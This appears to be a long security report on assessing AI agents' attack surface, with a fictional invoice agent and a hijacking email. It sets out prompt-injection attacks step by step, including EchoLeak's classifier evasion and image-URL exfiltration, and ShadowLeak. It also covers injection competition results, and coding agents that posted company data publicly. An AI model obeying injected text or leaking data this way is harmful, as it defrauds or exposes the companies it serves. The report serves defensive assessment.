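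For the later study, the researchers asked 20 experienced Linux administrators about the assumptions behind the metric. Nineteen agreed that methods and channels belong in it, and 17 agreed about data. Only nine agreed that the type of a data item indicates how much damage an attacker could do with it. Some who disagreed said that the damage depends on the method that processes the data. Agents illustrate this, since an attacker can do little damage through a supplier's message sitting in an archive but much more when the invoice agent reads it.

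Under the formal definitions, the invoice agent has entry points even though it opens no port. A method is a direct entry point if it calls another system and receives data in reply, as the agent's mailbox search does. The stored messages are untrusted data items because an attacker can write them and the agent later reads them. If text from a message passes through the model into the arguments of the tool that changes bank details, that tool is an indirect entry point. The researchers could not trace indirect entry points automatically and identified only some in the email servers and none in the file servers, so their totals are underestimates.

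The ratio of damage to effort is harder to apply. Only the agent's service account may change bank details, so an analyst might give that tool the effort value for a logged-in user, but an outsider who can influence the model through an email doesn't need a login. The damage value would also be low, because the account has ordinary privileges and the published examples count only technical damage. The general framework allows for financial loss, but someone at the company has to decide how much worse a diverted payment is than a crashed server.

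Sums can also hide one very dangerous item. Manadhata and Wing compare a system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, to a system with a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first gets the higher total although it seems safer. They didn't expect this to arise in practice, because the metric is meant for similar programs with comparable ratios. But a company's full inventory may contain hundreds of harmless services and one agent that can redirect supplier payments.

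### Scores for known flaws

Staff need scores for specific flaws to decide what to patch next. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether the attack requires an account or some action by a user. The analyst also rates the harm a successful attack could do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. A formula turns these answers into the score. A company can adjust the published score for its own circumstances, but many use it unchanged.

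The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. A flaw could have a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.01, meaning that exploitation would be very serious but has an estimated 1% chance of happening in that period. EPSS does not estimate the chance that attackers will target a particular company.

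CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws that evidence shows attackers have used. A flaw is either listed or not. The catalog is useful for setting priorities, but an unlisted flaw isn't necessarily safe, since attacks may go unnoticed.

All three add information that a count of ports and accounts lacks. A server with two open ports may need attention before a server with ten if criminals are exploiting a flaw in one of its two services. But all three cover only known flaws in products, and the invoice agent's software has none. The finance department's decision to let one agent both read a public mailbox and change bank details is not a flaw in any product's code. Researchers have since designed scores for agents that try to account for such combinations.

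### Carriers and eval functions

The theory in the 2003 paper covered more than the 20 features the paper counted. It described a typical worm or virus attack in three steps. The attacker sends an executable (something a program can run) inside a piece of data called a carrier, such as an email message. A program such as a browser extracts the executable. An interpreter then runs it and changes something on the machine. The paper called programs that execute data "eval functions", and its examples included browsers, mail programs, databases and scripting engines.

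They applied these terms to a flaw that Microsoft announced in February 2002. A Windows component that displayed web pages did not check the length of embedded objects, so an object longer than 512 bytes could make it run an attacker's code. The carrier was a web page. An attacker could put the page on a website and wait for a victim to visit, or send it in an email that the victim only had to preview. Neither attack required an open port on the victim's computer.

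Howard and colleagues wrote that calculating an attack surface includes determining the types and numbers of carriers and eval functions. Their own quotient leaves out carriers and covers eval functions only partly, for example by recording whether the browser and the mail program will run three kinds of script. They had good reason to start with what was easy to count, such as open sockets, since a machine has no definite number of dangerous emails.

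Later tools also focused on configuration. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) notes that Microsoft's Attack Surface Analyzer detected changes in a system's configuration but not in its code. Yet attacks often involve stored data. Manadhata and colleagues derived 202 observations about vulnerabilities from 110 Microsoft security bulletins, and 108 of those observations mentioned a data item that an attacker had to use.

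An agent resembles an eval function in that outside content can determine what it does. For the invoice agent, a supplier's message would be the carrier, and a sentence in it asking for a change of bank details would be the payload. An inventory that followed the 2003 theory would therefore list the agent as a program that executes data and the mailbox as a place where carriers arrive.

Howard and his co-authors defined an eval function by its side effects. An agent's side effects come from its scaffolding and tools, so the model alone does not meet that definition. An assessor therefore has to evaluate the whole agent, including its tools and the account it uses.

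An agent is also less predictable than the comparison suggests. A script interpreter follows the rules of a programming language, so the same script in the same conditions normally does the same thing. A model may ignore an instruction in one message and follow a slightly reworded version in another. Counting an agent as one eval function doesn't show how often it will follow an attacker's text. The company can find that out only by testing.

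The old remedies are also hard to apply to AI agents. In the paper's terms, turning off macros removes an eval function, and blocking attachments keeps executables from reaching one. Both work because people can still read their email without macros or certain attachments. But the invoice agent has to read suppliers' messages to do its job, and filtering by file type can't separate the safe sentences from those that might redirect it.

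A more basic problem is that the paper defines a vulnerability as a difference between a system's actual and intended behavior, which can be hard to identify for an agent. For the flaw in Windows, the difference was clear, and a programmer could add the missing length check. But the company intends the agent to update a supplier's record when the supplier changes banks. A genuine supplier and an impostor could send the same sentence, and the agent could respond with the same tool call. Whether the result is correct depends on who wrote the message and whether that person had authority to request the change, and checking the wording alone can't establish either.

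## What the standard inventory finds when a company runs AI agents

The hypothetical invoice agent barely changes the inventory or its scores because its owners configured it carefully. Many real agents are configured much less carefully. Companies and their staff have put agent software on the open internet, left it unpatched for months and given it keys that never expire. The standard inventory is good at finding such problems if the assessor knows the agent exists.

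### Agent services open to the internet

OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to email, calendars and other services. Users control it through a web page that, by default, only programs on the same machine can reach. The developers advise anyone who wants remote access to use an encrypted tunnel, but some users put the page directly on the internet. Censys, a company that scans the whole public IPv4 address space, describes this in *OpenClaw in the Wild*. It searched its records for the page's title and found 21,639 copies on 31 January 2026. Most required a token before a visitor could do anything.

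Higher counts soon followed. *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* (Infosecurity Magazine) gives an early February total from SecurityScorecard, another security company, and *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gives a later one. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) gives Censys's count for the end of March, and *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) gives Censys's July count.

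| Date in 2026 | Exposed copies of OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 |
| Early February | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 |
| 31 March | 63,070 |
| July | More than 54,000 |

Censys's count of exposed copies nearly tripled between January and March. CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen sharply since February, but it was comparing SecurityScorecard's count with Censys's. Constantinescu noted that the February total had jumped from counts reported the same day, which new installations alone can hardly explain. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, repeats a claim of about 500,000 exposed copies in late March, roughly eight times what Censys confirmed with live probes around then. These totals are poor evidence of how many copies exist. A company can still run the same search on its own addresses, where it can check every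 result.

MCP servers, which give agents access to tools and data, are harder to find. They have no standard port (Padilla 2026, *Exposed by Design*), so an ordinary port scan may show only a web server. To recognize one, the scanner has to send the protocol's opening message and check the reply. Censys did this from 24 to 28 April 2026 and found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 addresses (*MCP Servers on the Internet*). It read each server's list of tools without calling any of them. Judging by the tools' names, 687 services offered control of the underlying system, for example by running commands. Some were probably fakes. Censys suspected that one server, apparently full of a company's API keys, was a honeypot, a decoy that researchers set up to study attackers.

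By 6 May, the count had passed 21,000, but Censys had begun collecting this data less than two weeks earlier, so some of the increase probably came from its scanner finding systems that were already online.

Finding a server does not show whether strangers can use it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-facing machines, and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. About 41% offered their tools without authentication. The researchers examined a random selection of these, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a customer database that a company had meant to be internal, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. A scan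 from outside would have revealed that it was exposed.

Model servers are also exposed. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, accepts only local connections until somebody changes one setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded a cumulative total of 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days of scanning. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. About 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS treats as a sign that they can execute code and reach other systems. This probably overstates the danger, because a model only generates tool calls and other software has to run them.

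Any scheduled search can miss short-lived servers. Padilla confirmed 464 MCP servers in one measurement in July 2026 and could no longer find 41.6% of them about three days later. A company that searches its network every seven days, as CISA requires of federal agencies, could miss a server that existed only from Tuesday to Friday.

Outsiders are looking for these services too, and not only at well-known companies. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host with nothing special on it and found scanners probing for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials.

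### Known flaws in agent software

Agent software has the same kinds of flaws as other software, and the step that matches versions with published flaws works on it as usual. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that Langflow, a free framework for building AI workflows, accumulated 18 published vulnerabilities between 2024 and 2026. Four are in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have exploited. The catalog also includes a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. This flaw allows SQL injection, which means an attacker can run database commands by putting them in an ordinary input, without logging in first.

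The most widely exposed AI-related product in Censys's July data was n8n, which connects business applications to AI models and stores the credentials for them. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 113,926 n8n servers and could read the version on 89%. Of those, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw, and the median server was about four months behind. Censys inferred this from version numbers and did not try to break in, so some of these servers may have other protection. Updating is still an easy decision for a company that finds an outdated server on its own network.

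A company can follow the advisory for one OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, to a fix. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a web link, connected to that server without asking, and sent it the user's token. An attacker could therefore create a link containing his own server's address and receive the token when a user clicked it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that he could then use the token to take full control of the victim's OpenClaw and run code on the machine. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29.

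A company responding to the advisory first has to find its copies of OpenClaw, using a credentialed scan that lists the software installed on each machine. A port scan from outside would miss copies that accept only local connections, and these can still be attacked because the user's own browser makes the connection. The company should then update every copy older than 2026.1.29 and replace its token, because an attacker who already has the token could keep using it after the update. It should also replace any other credentials that an intruder could have copied. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) notes that the affected control interfaces store API credentials for several AI services. A second scan then confirms that no old version remains.

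Many owners were slower to apply the fix. Infosecurity Magazine reported that SecurityScorecard's February scan found 12,812 copies of OpenClaw open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on them over the network. The article described 63% of all observed copies as vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The two percentages may use different criteria or dates, so neither is a good estimate of how many owners had applied this fix.

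Version matching works less well for software that a company wrote itself. Almost half of the MCP services in Censys's scan had a set of tools that no other service shared, which suggests that many were custom-made. A custom server has no entry in a database of product flaws. Padilla tested 414 MCP servers directly and reported 68 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and path traversal, where an attacker names a file outside the folder they are supposed to use. Padilla worked alone with his own tool, and 49 of the 68 advisories were still confidential, so outsiders can't yet check most of them. But these are familiar types of flaw that an ordinary application security test looks for.

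Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* reached a similar conclusion from source code. The study used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server repositories and estimated that 3.1% to 8.6% contained exploitable flaws. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI flagged were exploitable, so a company that uses this method needs people to check the results.

### Keys and forgotten agents

An agent's credentials often keep working after the company has stopped using the agent. Arrakis Security, which sells protection for agents, examined thousands of them in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026), 19% of the agents used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agent's configuration. About 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days. Some of those may have been waiting for a quarterly task,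 so the 44% that had not run for 180 days are better evidence of neglect.

A dormant agent can still be dangerous if outsiders can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without checking who sent the request. Once triggered, the agent runs with all the access it had when it was last in use.

The account and permission steps of the standard inventory would reveal an idle agent and what its key gives access to. The assessor can check the key's expiry date at the same time. The 2,312 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found using static tokens or API keys need the same checks.

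OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them at another service without sharing their password, can replace many static keys, but it also needs testing. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 MCP servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Padilla found no OAuth on 91.8% of the servers he tested, but a server without OAuth may still require a password or key, so that figure is not the share of servers open to everyone.

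### Why agents go unlisted

All of this depends on the agent being in the inventory, and agents are easy to leave out. An employee can create one inside a business application the company already uses, so there is no new server to discover and the agent may appear only in that application's settings. The chief executive of Arrakis told Help Net Security that in most companies nobody owns an agent once people stop using it. He has a product to sell, but his claim is consistent with how companies have long lost track of service accounts.

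Other agents run on laptops, where an MCP server may have no network port because the agent starts it as a program on the same machine and exchanges text with it directly. Padilla notes that such a server runs as the local user and has that user's access to files. No port scan can find it. Software on the laptop that reports installed programs may find it, if the assessor knows what to look for and the laptop belongs to the company.

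An agent may also act under an employee's login. The directory then has no separate entry for the agent, and the agent's actions appear in the logs as the employee's. The account list is correct, but the assessor can't tell from it that an agent sometimes uses the account, or what text the agent reads.

TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* describes a case that combines the last two problems. Developers had asked coding agents to show that visual changes worked. GitHub, which hosted their code, would not display images from a private repository where reviewers needed them, so the agents created public repositories for the screenshots. Researchers at Glow Security found more than 13,000 such images from 343 organizations. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent on a laptop had posted billing records through the developer's personal GitHub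 account. The company's security team had not noticed, since neither the account nor the repository belonged to the company.

### What the surveys can establish

Such cases prove that companies have agents they don't know about, but not how common this is, and the survey evidence on that is weak. The AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for AI agents, published a briefing with input from more than 40 security executives. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* quotes the briefing's finding that only 21% of executives had complete visibility into "agent permissions, tool usage, or data access patterns". The article doesn't give the sample size or the survey question.

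An executive who knows about nearly every agent and one who knows about none would both fall outside the 21%. The "or" in the wording also leaves it unclear whether complete knowledge of permissions alone was enough. Executives were also reporting what they believed they could see, and an unregistered agent does not change that belief.

The same briefing estimates that the average enterprise has 1,200 unofficial AI applications. That figure would include employees' personal chatbot accounts, so it doesn't measure how many agents have access to company systems.

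An assessor can infer little from a growth rate about how many agents to expect without knowing the starting number. *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface* (Palmer, 2026) covers a report by the security company Sophos, which cites research by another vendor, BeyondTrust, finding that active agents in enterprises rose by 466.7% in a year. A company that went from 3 agents to 17 would have that growth rate, and so would one that went from 3,000 to 17,000.

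Arrakis's figures are somewhat better because they come from real configurations. But its customers are not a random sample, since they presumably bought the product because they had agents to worry about. The 19% with permanent keys is good evidence that the problem exists in working systems, but not of how common it is in companies generally. Internet scans are easier to check, since another researcher can repeat them, but they miss everything behind a firewall. A company would learn more from its own records of software installations, OAuth grants and payments to AI suppliers than from any of these percentages.

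### The SpecterOps argument

So many of these failures are familiar that agents may need no new kind of assessment. Russel Van Tuyl of SpecterOps, which develops BloodHound, came close to this view in April 2026. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) argues that most AI risk in companies comes from old security mistakes in systems that now have more access and autonomy. Most companies build applications around models rather than the models themselves, and these applications have web servers, databases, accounts and tokens that attackers already know how to exploit.

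In Van Tuyl's account, an attacker takes over an identity, finds out what it can access, steals a token or session, moves to the next system and repeats this until reaching the target. AI makes this route more rewarding because companies connect one assistant to many systems and relax their usual limits to make it useful. Van Tuyl cites the Salesloft Drift incident, in which attackers obtained credentials, stole OAuth tokens belonging to a chatbot's connections and used them to reach other systems and data, without needing to fool a model. He advises companies to start by asking what identity the AI system has, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access.

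The evidence is a consultant's experience, with no counts to support it, and a firm that specializes in identities will tend to find identity problems. But the scans and flaws described above support much of his case, and a company that ignored it would leave easy routes open to attackers.

He also concedes that prompt injection is new, and compares it to persuading a person. In his other main example, an attack involving the coding assistant Cline, indirect prompt injection led to a software supply-chain problem. He says that when a system reads untrusted content and can also act, the gap between reading and executing "becomes the whole problem". Yet his practical advice, which covers identities, permissions, attack paths and available actions, includes no step for recording who wrote the content.

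| Failure | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| MCP server that any outsider can use | Scan of ports and services |
| Old Langflow release with a published flaw | Software versions |
| Forgotten agent with a working key | Accounts, owners and last use |
| Chatbot token that opens other systems | Effective permissions and attack graph |
| Email that makes the invoice agent change bank details | People who can write to each content source |

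Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, describe an attacker by four abilities: reaching the system over a network, injecting messages that agents read, influencing the skills and extensions that agents load, and using the local machine. The standard inventory has good information about network reach and local access but almost none about the other two. An attacker can be very capable of either without controlling any account at the company.

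Van Tuyl's four questions have clear answers for the invoice agent, and the answer to the last is that somebody could divert a supplier's payment. This answer is more useful than the agent's score because it shows the finance department the possible loss.

The answers don't identify everyone who could cause that loss. The attack graph adds the administrators of the application server, but not an impostor who writes to the public mailbox. Removing the right to change bank details would stop the attack no matter who attempted it, but finance uses that right and wants to keep it. To include the impostor, the assessor has to ask who can write to each of the agent's content sources.

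## The content an agent reads as a way in

An impostor who wants to divert a supplier's payment can start with an ordinary email. Suppose he sends the fictional company's public mailbox an invoice in the name of Alder Paper, one of its suppliers. Below the total, he writes that the finance manager has approved new bank details for Alder, and he asks whoever handles the invoice to update the record first.

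### One email, from arrival to tool call

The mail server accepts the message because it is set up to accept mail from strangers. The message has no executable attachment or suspicious link, so the spam filter will probably let it through. The agent later searches the mailbox, and the scaffolding adds the message to the context. If the model treats the line about bank details as part of its task, it proposes a call to the tool that changes them, with the impostor's account number as the argument. The scaffolding runs the call under the service account, the supplier database accepts it, and the next payment to Alder goes to the impostor.

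| Step | Port scan | Account review | Vulnerability scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message reaches the mail server | Mail port open, as intended | Nothing, since the sender has no account | No known flaw |
| Agent searches the mailbox | No new port, since the agent makes the connection | Service account used its right to read mail | No known flaw |
| Message enters the context | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
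| Model proposes the change | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Database accepts the change | Database port open to the application server | Service account used its right to change bank details | No known flaw |

Every entry is accurate, and none would prompt an assessor to look further. The attack succeeds or fails in the third and fourth rows, where text enters the context and the model produces a tool call. Neither event involves a new connection, a login or a software change. Even after the theft, the company's records show an authorized account making a permitted change.

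### The comparison with SQL injection

Security staff who hear about prompt injection often think of SQL injection, which can happen when a program joins its own database command to text a visitor has typed, such as a name to search for. Parameterised queries reliably fix this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as part of the command.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned against this comparison in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A language model has no separate place for data, because it predicts each token, or short piece of text, from everything in the context. Any markers developers put around a supplier's message are also part of that context. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

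He also advises against relying on filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly. The false Alder invoice contains no such phrase, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also stop genuine suppliers' requests.

If a company can't rule out a successful injection, it has to limit the damage. In David C's worst case, the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. He recommends that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges, a rule taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the invoice agent could not change bank details while handling a message from the public mailbox.

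To apply this rule, the company has to know who could have written each piece of text in the context, including text copied from elsewhere.

### Listing sources by who can write to them

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call an attacker who controls content that an agent may read a "malicious content provider". They recommend treating web pages, emails and uploaded documents as hostile, unlike vetted collections with access control.

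Only the company's 900 staff can edit the staff wiki, but outsiders can still get text into it, so it may not belong with the vetted collections. If an employee pastes suppliers' emails into a page of notes, for example, an outsider who writes to that employee can add text to the wiki without an account. The page's edit history doesn't show this, because it lists the employee as the author.

An assessor can handle copying in the same way as nested groups. Let D(s) be the people who can write to source *s* directly. Let T(s) be the set that contains *s*, every source from which people or programs copy text into *s*, every source from which text is copied into those, and so on. The people whose text can reach the agent through *s* are then

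W(s) = the union of D(t) over all t in T(s).

The agent reads the wiki, which 900 staff can edit, and the public mailbox, which anyone can write to. Anyone can therefore write something that the agent will read.

| Content source | Direct writers | Route for outsiders' text |
|---|---|---|
| Public mailbox | Anyone | Direct |
| Supplier portal | Holders of 400 supplier accounts | Direct |
| Web pages | Anyone | Direct |
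| Staff wiki | 900 staff | Copying, if staff paste in emails |
| Supplier database | 12 finance staff | Copying into free-text fields, if it has any |

Outsiders can write directly to three of the five sources. The supplier portal is the safest of the three because each message comes from a known account that the company can suspend, though anyone who steals a supplier's password can write there too. Whether outside text reaches the wiki depends on whether staff copy it there, so the assessor has to ask them and read some of the pages. Programs can also copy outside text into a source, for instance by turning a form submitted on the company's website into a record.

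W(s) is deliberately conservative, so it includes everyone whose text might reach the agent, even if an employee reads each message before pasting it and would reject an odd one. That check may catch a clumsy instruction, but it does little against text in a white or tiny font, which the employee may copy without seeing. The supplier database is safer because a field that accepts only an account number can hold a false number but not a paragraph of instructions.

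### EchoLeak

Some products combine outsiders' text with internal documents by design. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal sites and chats for relevant passages, which it adds to the model's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, made Copilot send out internal data by emailing an employee, although only employees can use Copilot. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

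The attack entered through one email, which could come from any outside address. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but Aim's email was worded as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through. The email was long, with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as leave and onboarding. Each section repeated the instructions, so Copilot was more likely to retrieve a section containing them when the employee asked an ordinary question.

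Once Copilot had read the email, the attacker's text and the company's internal material were in the same context. The attacker's instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information from that context in the address of an image. When the employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, it sent the information out as part of the address. Microsoft filtered outside links from Copilot's answers and allowed images only from a list of approved sites. But the filter missed one way of writing a link, and a service on an approved Microsoft site would fetch outside addresses for anyone. The attacker had also written in the email that the reader should never refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it as a source.

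The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mail, files and chats. It was limited to what Copilot had collected for that conversation, so an attacker couldn't browse the company's files at will. The attack was "zero-click" in that the employee never had to open the email or click a link, but the employee did have to ask Copilot something.

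Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, partial fixes followed in April and the full one in May, and the public advisory appeared on 11 June. Nobody has found evidence that criminals used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of embedded images and the type of link that the filter had missed. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain situations. Stripping links blocks one way for data to leave but does not change how the model treats a persuasive sentence. Keeping outside messages away from Copilot removes the content source, but Copilot then can't give answers that depend on those messages.

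A customer's vulnerability scanner could not have reported EchoLeak as an open problem, because there was no public entry to match until 11 June, after Microsoft had installed the fix. An earlier entry would have been little help. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists the product as an exclusively hosted service and gives no version number, so a scanner has nothing on the company's machines to compare it with.

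The same record has two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both rated it as easy to exploit over a network without an account or any action by the user, but they disagreed on whether the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could alter anything. The record also includes an EPSS estimate of about a 7% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, which is difficult to interpret because Microsoft has already removed the flaw from its service.

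Aim Labs, whose parent company sold protection for AI applications, called EchoLeak the first attack of its kind. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considered it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one of these predecessors in Copilot itself, a flaw found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user still had to click the link, so EchoLeak's advance was to remove that step.

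A similar demonstration in 2025, ShadowLeak, used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can read a Gmail inbox and browse the web. An email with hidden instructions made the tool find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included data from them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in any log from the user's browser or the company's machines. The provider had fixed the problem by early August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it.

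### Instructions found on live web pages

Researchers staged EchoLeak and ShadowLeak to prove that such attacks were possible. Studies of the public web show which injections other people publish. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public crawl from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. They reviewed the matches because many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Including some pages from two search engines for internet-facing machines, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

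In the crawl alone, about eight pages in a million contained an injection. Most of the injections were crude, and the most common template told the model to return random numbers. Many others were defensive, such as notices forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information. The researchers found 157 attempts to run a destructive or otherwise unwanted command, and only 13 to extract data, such as a system's secrets or its standing instructions.

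About 81% of the injections in the crawl came from the site's own operator, 18% from third parties who had posted something like a job advertisement, and 2% from users' comments. When an agent reads web pages, the assessor therefore has to consider everyone who can write on a trusted site, not just its owner. Visitors could not see 87% of all injections. Many were in parts of a page that browsers never display, so an employee who checked a page after the agent had read it would usually notice nothing.

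Google ran a similar search on repeated snapshots of the public web but left out social media. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known patterns and used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, but most authors seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. The growth rate doesn't show how many malicious pages there were.

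Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 100 of the injections they had found worked, by giving each page to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. In six of those runs, the model identified the injection and still followed it. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden. The rate for raw pages was 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so the low rate isn't good evidence of resistance.

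An agent that reads a random web page is thus unlikely to encounter an effective attack. However, both studies searched for known patterns. Neither the EchoLeak email nor the false Alder invoice contains the usual phrases, so a similar page would probably not have been counted. A thief who wants Alder's money will also write an attack specifically for Alder's agent, rather than leave a prank on a random website, and will try again if the first attempt fails.

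### Two public competitions

Competitions with prize money are a better guide to what determined attackers can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which participants attacked simulated agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, usually without the user noticing the attack. In one scenario, the participant had to make an assistant that was checking for urgent messages mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

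An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also allowed direct prompt injection.

| | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The similar totals don't show that agents failed to improve, since the models, scenarios and rules all differed. The published percentages are also hard to compare. In the 2025 paper, the average success rate was 27.1% for indirect injection and 5.7% for direct. For actions that the agent was supposed to refuse, the figures were 36.8% and 4.2%. These averages can't be shares of all attempts, because the overall average is 12.7% and only 3.4% of attempts succeeded. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack several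 times before submitting it for judging. Successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so the "attack success rate" could differ by a factor of four depending on which was counted.

The 2025 figures show that indirect injection worked much more often than direct injection in the same competition, so an inventory of the agent's users would have missed the more successful attackers.

The rates per attempt in 2026 ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

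1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 39% chance in a hundred. At 8.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%.

In practice, the chance of success varies between attempts. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30. They probably made more attempts on some scenarios than others, but the gap suggests that the model was weak in certain situations and strong in many more. The company needs to know which kind of situation its invoice agent is in, and a model's average attack success rate doesn't show this.

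Some conditions favored the attackers. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, whereas the impostor has to guess both. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, and the one model tested both ways was somewhat more resistant with it on. But participants couldn't adapt an attack over several messages in one conversation, as the impostor could by answering the company's emails. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

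Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, and those companies' models were in the contest. The organizers hid the models' names from participants and used automated judges, which left less room for favoritism. The rates apply to 2025 models, so a company that runs a newer model needs a rate measured on that model, with the number of attempts stated.

### Whether better training is closing the gap

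Some of the results support the view that developers are solving the problem by training. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all its models and on two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the successor, because the set includes attacks chosen for having worked on the older model. But there were at most nine of these per scenario, and without them the older model's rate would still be above a third. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 2.5%. In the competition itself, the more capable Claude models were also more resistant, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. The proprietary models that Khodayari and colleagues tested complied with the injections from live web pages in only 0.6% of runs.

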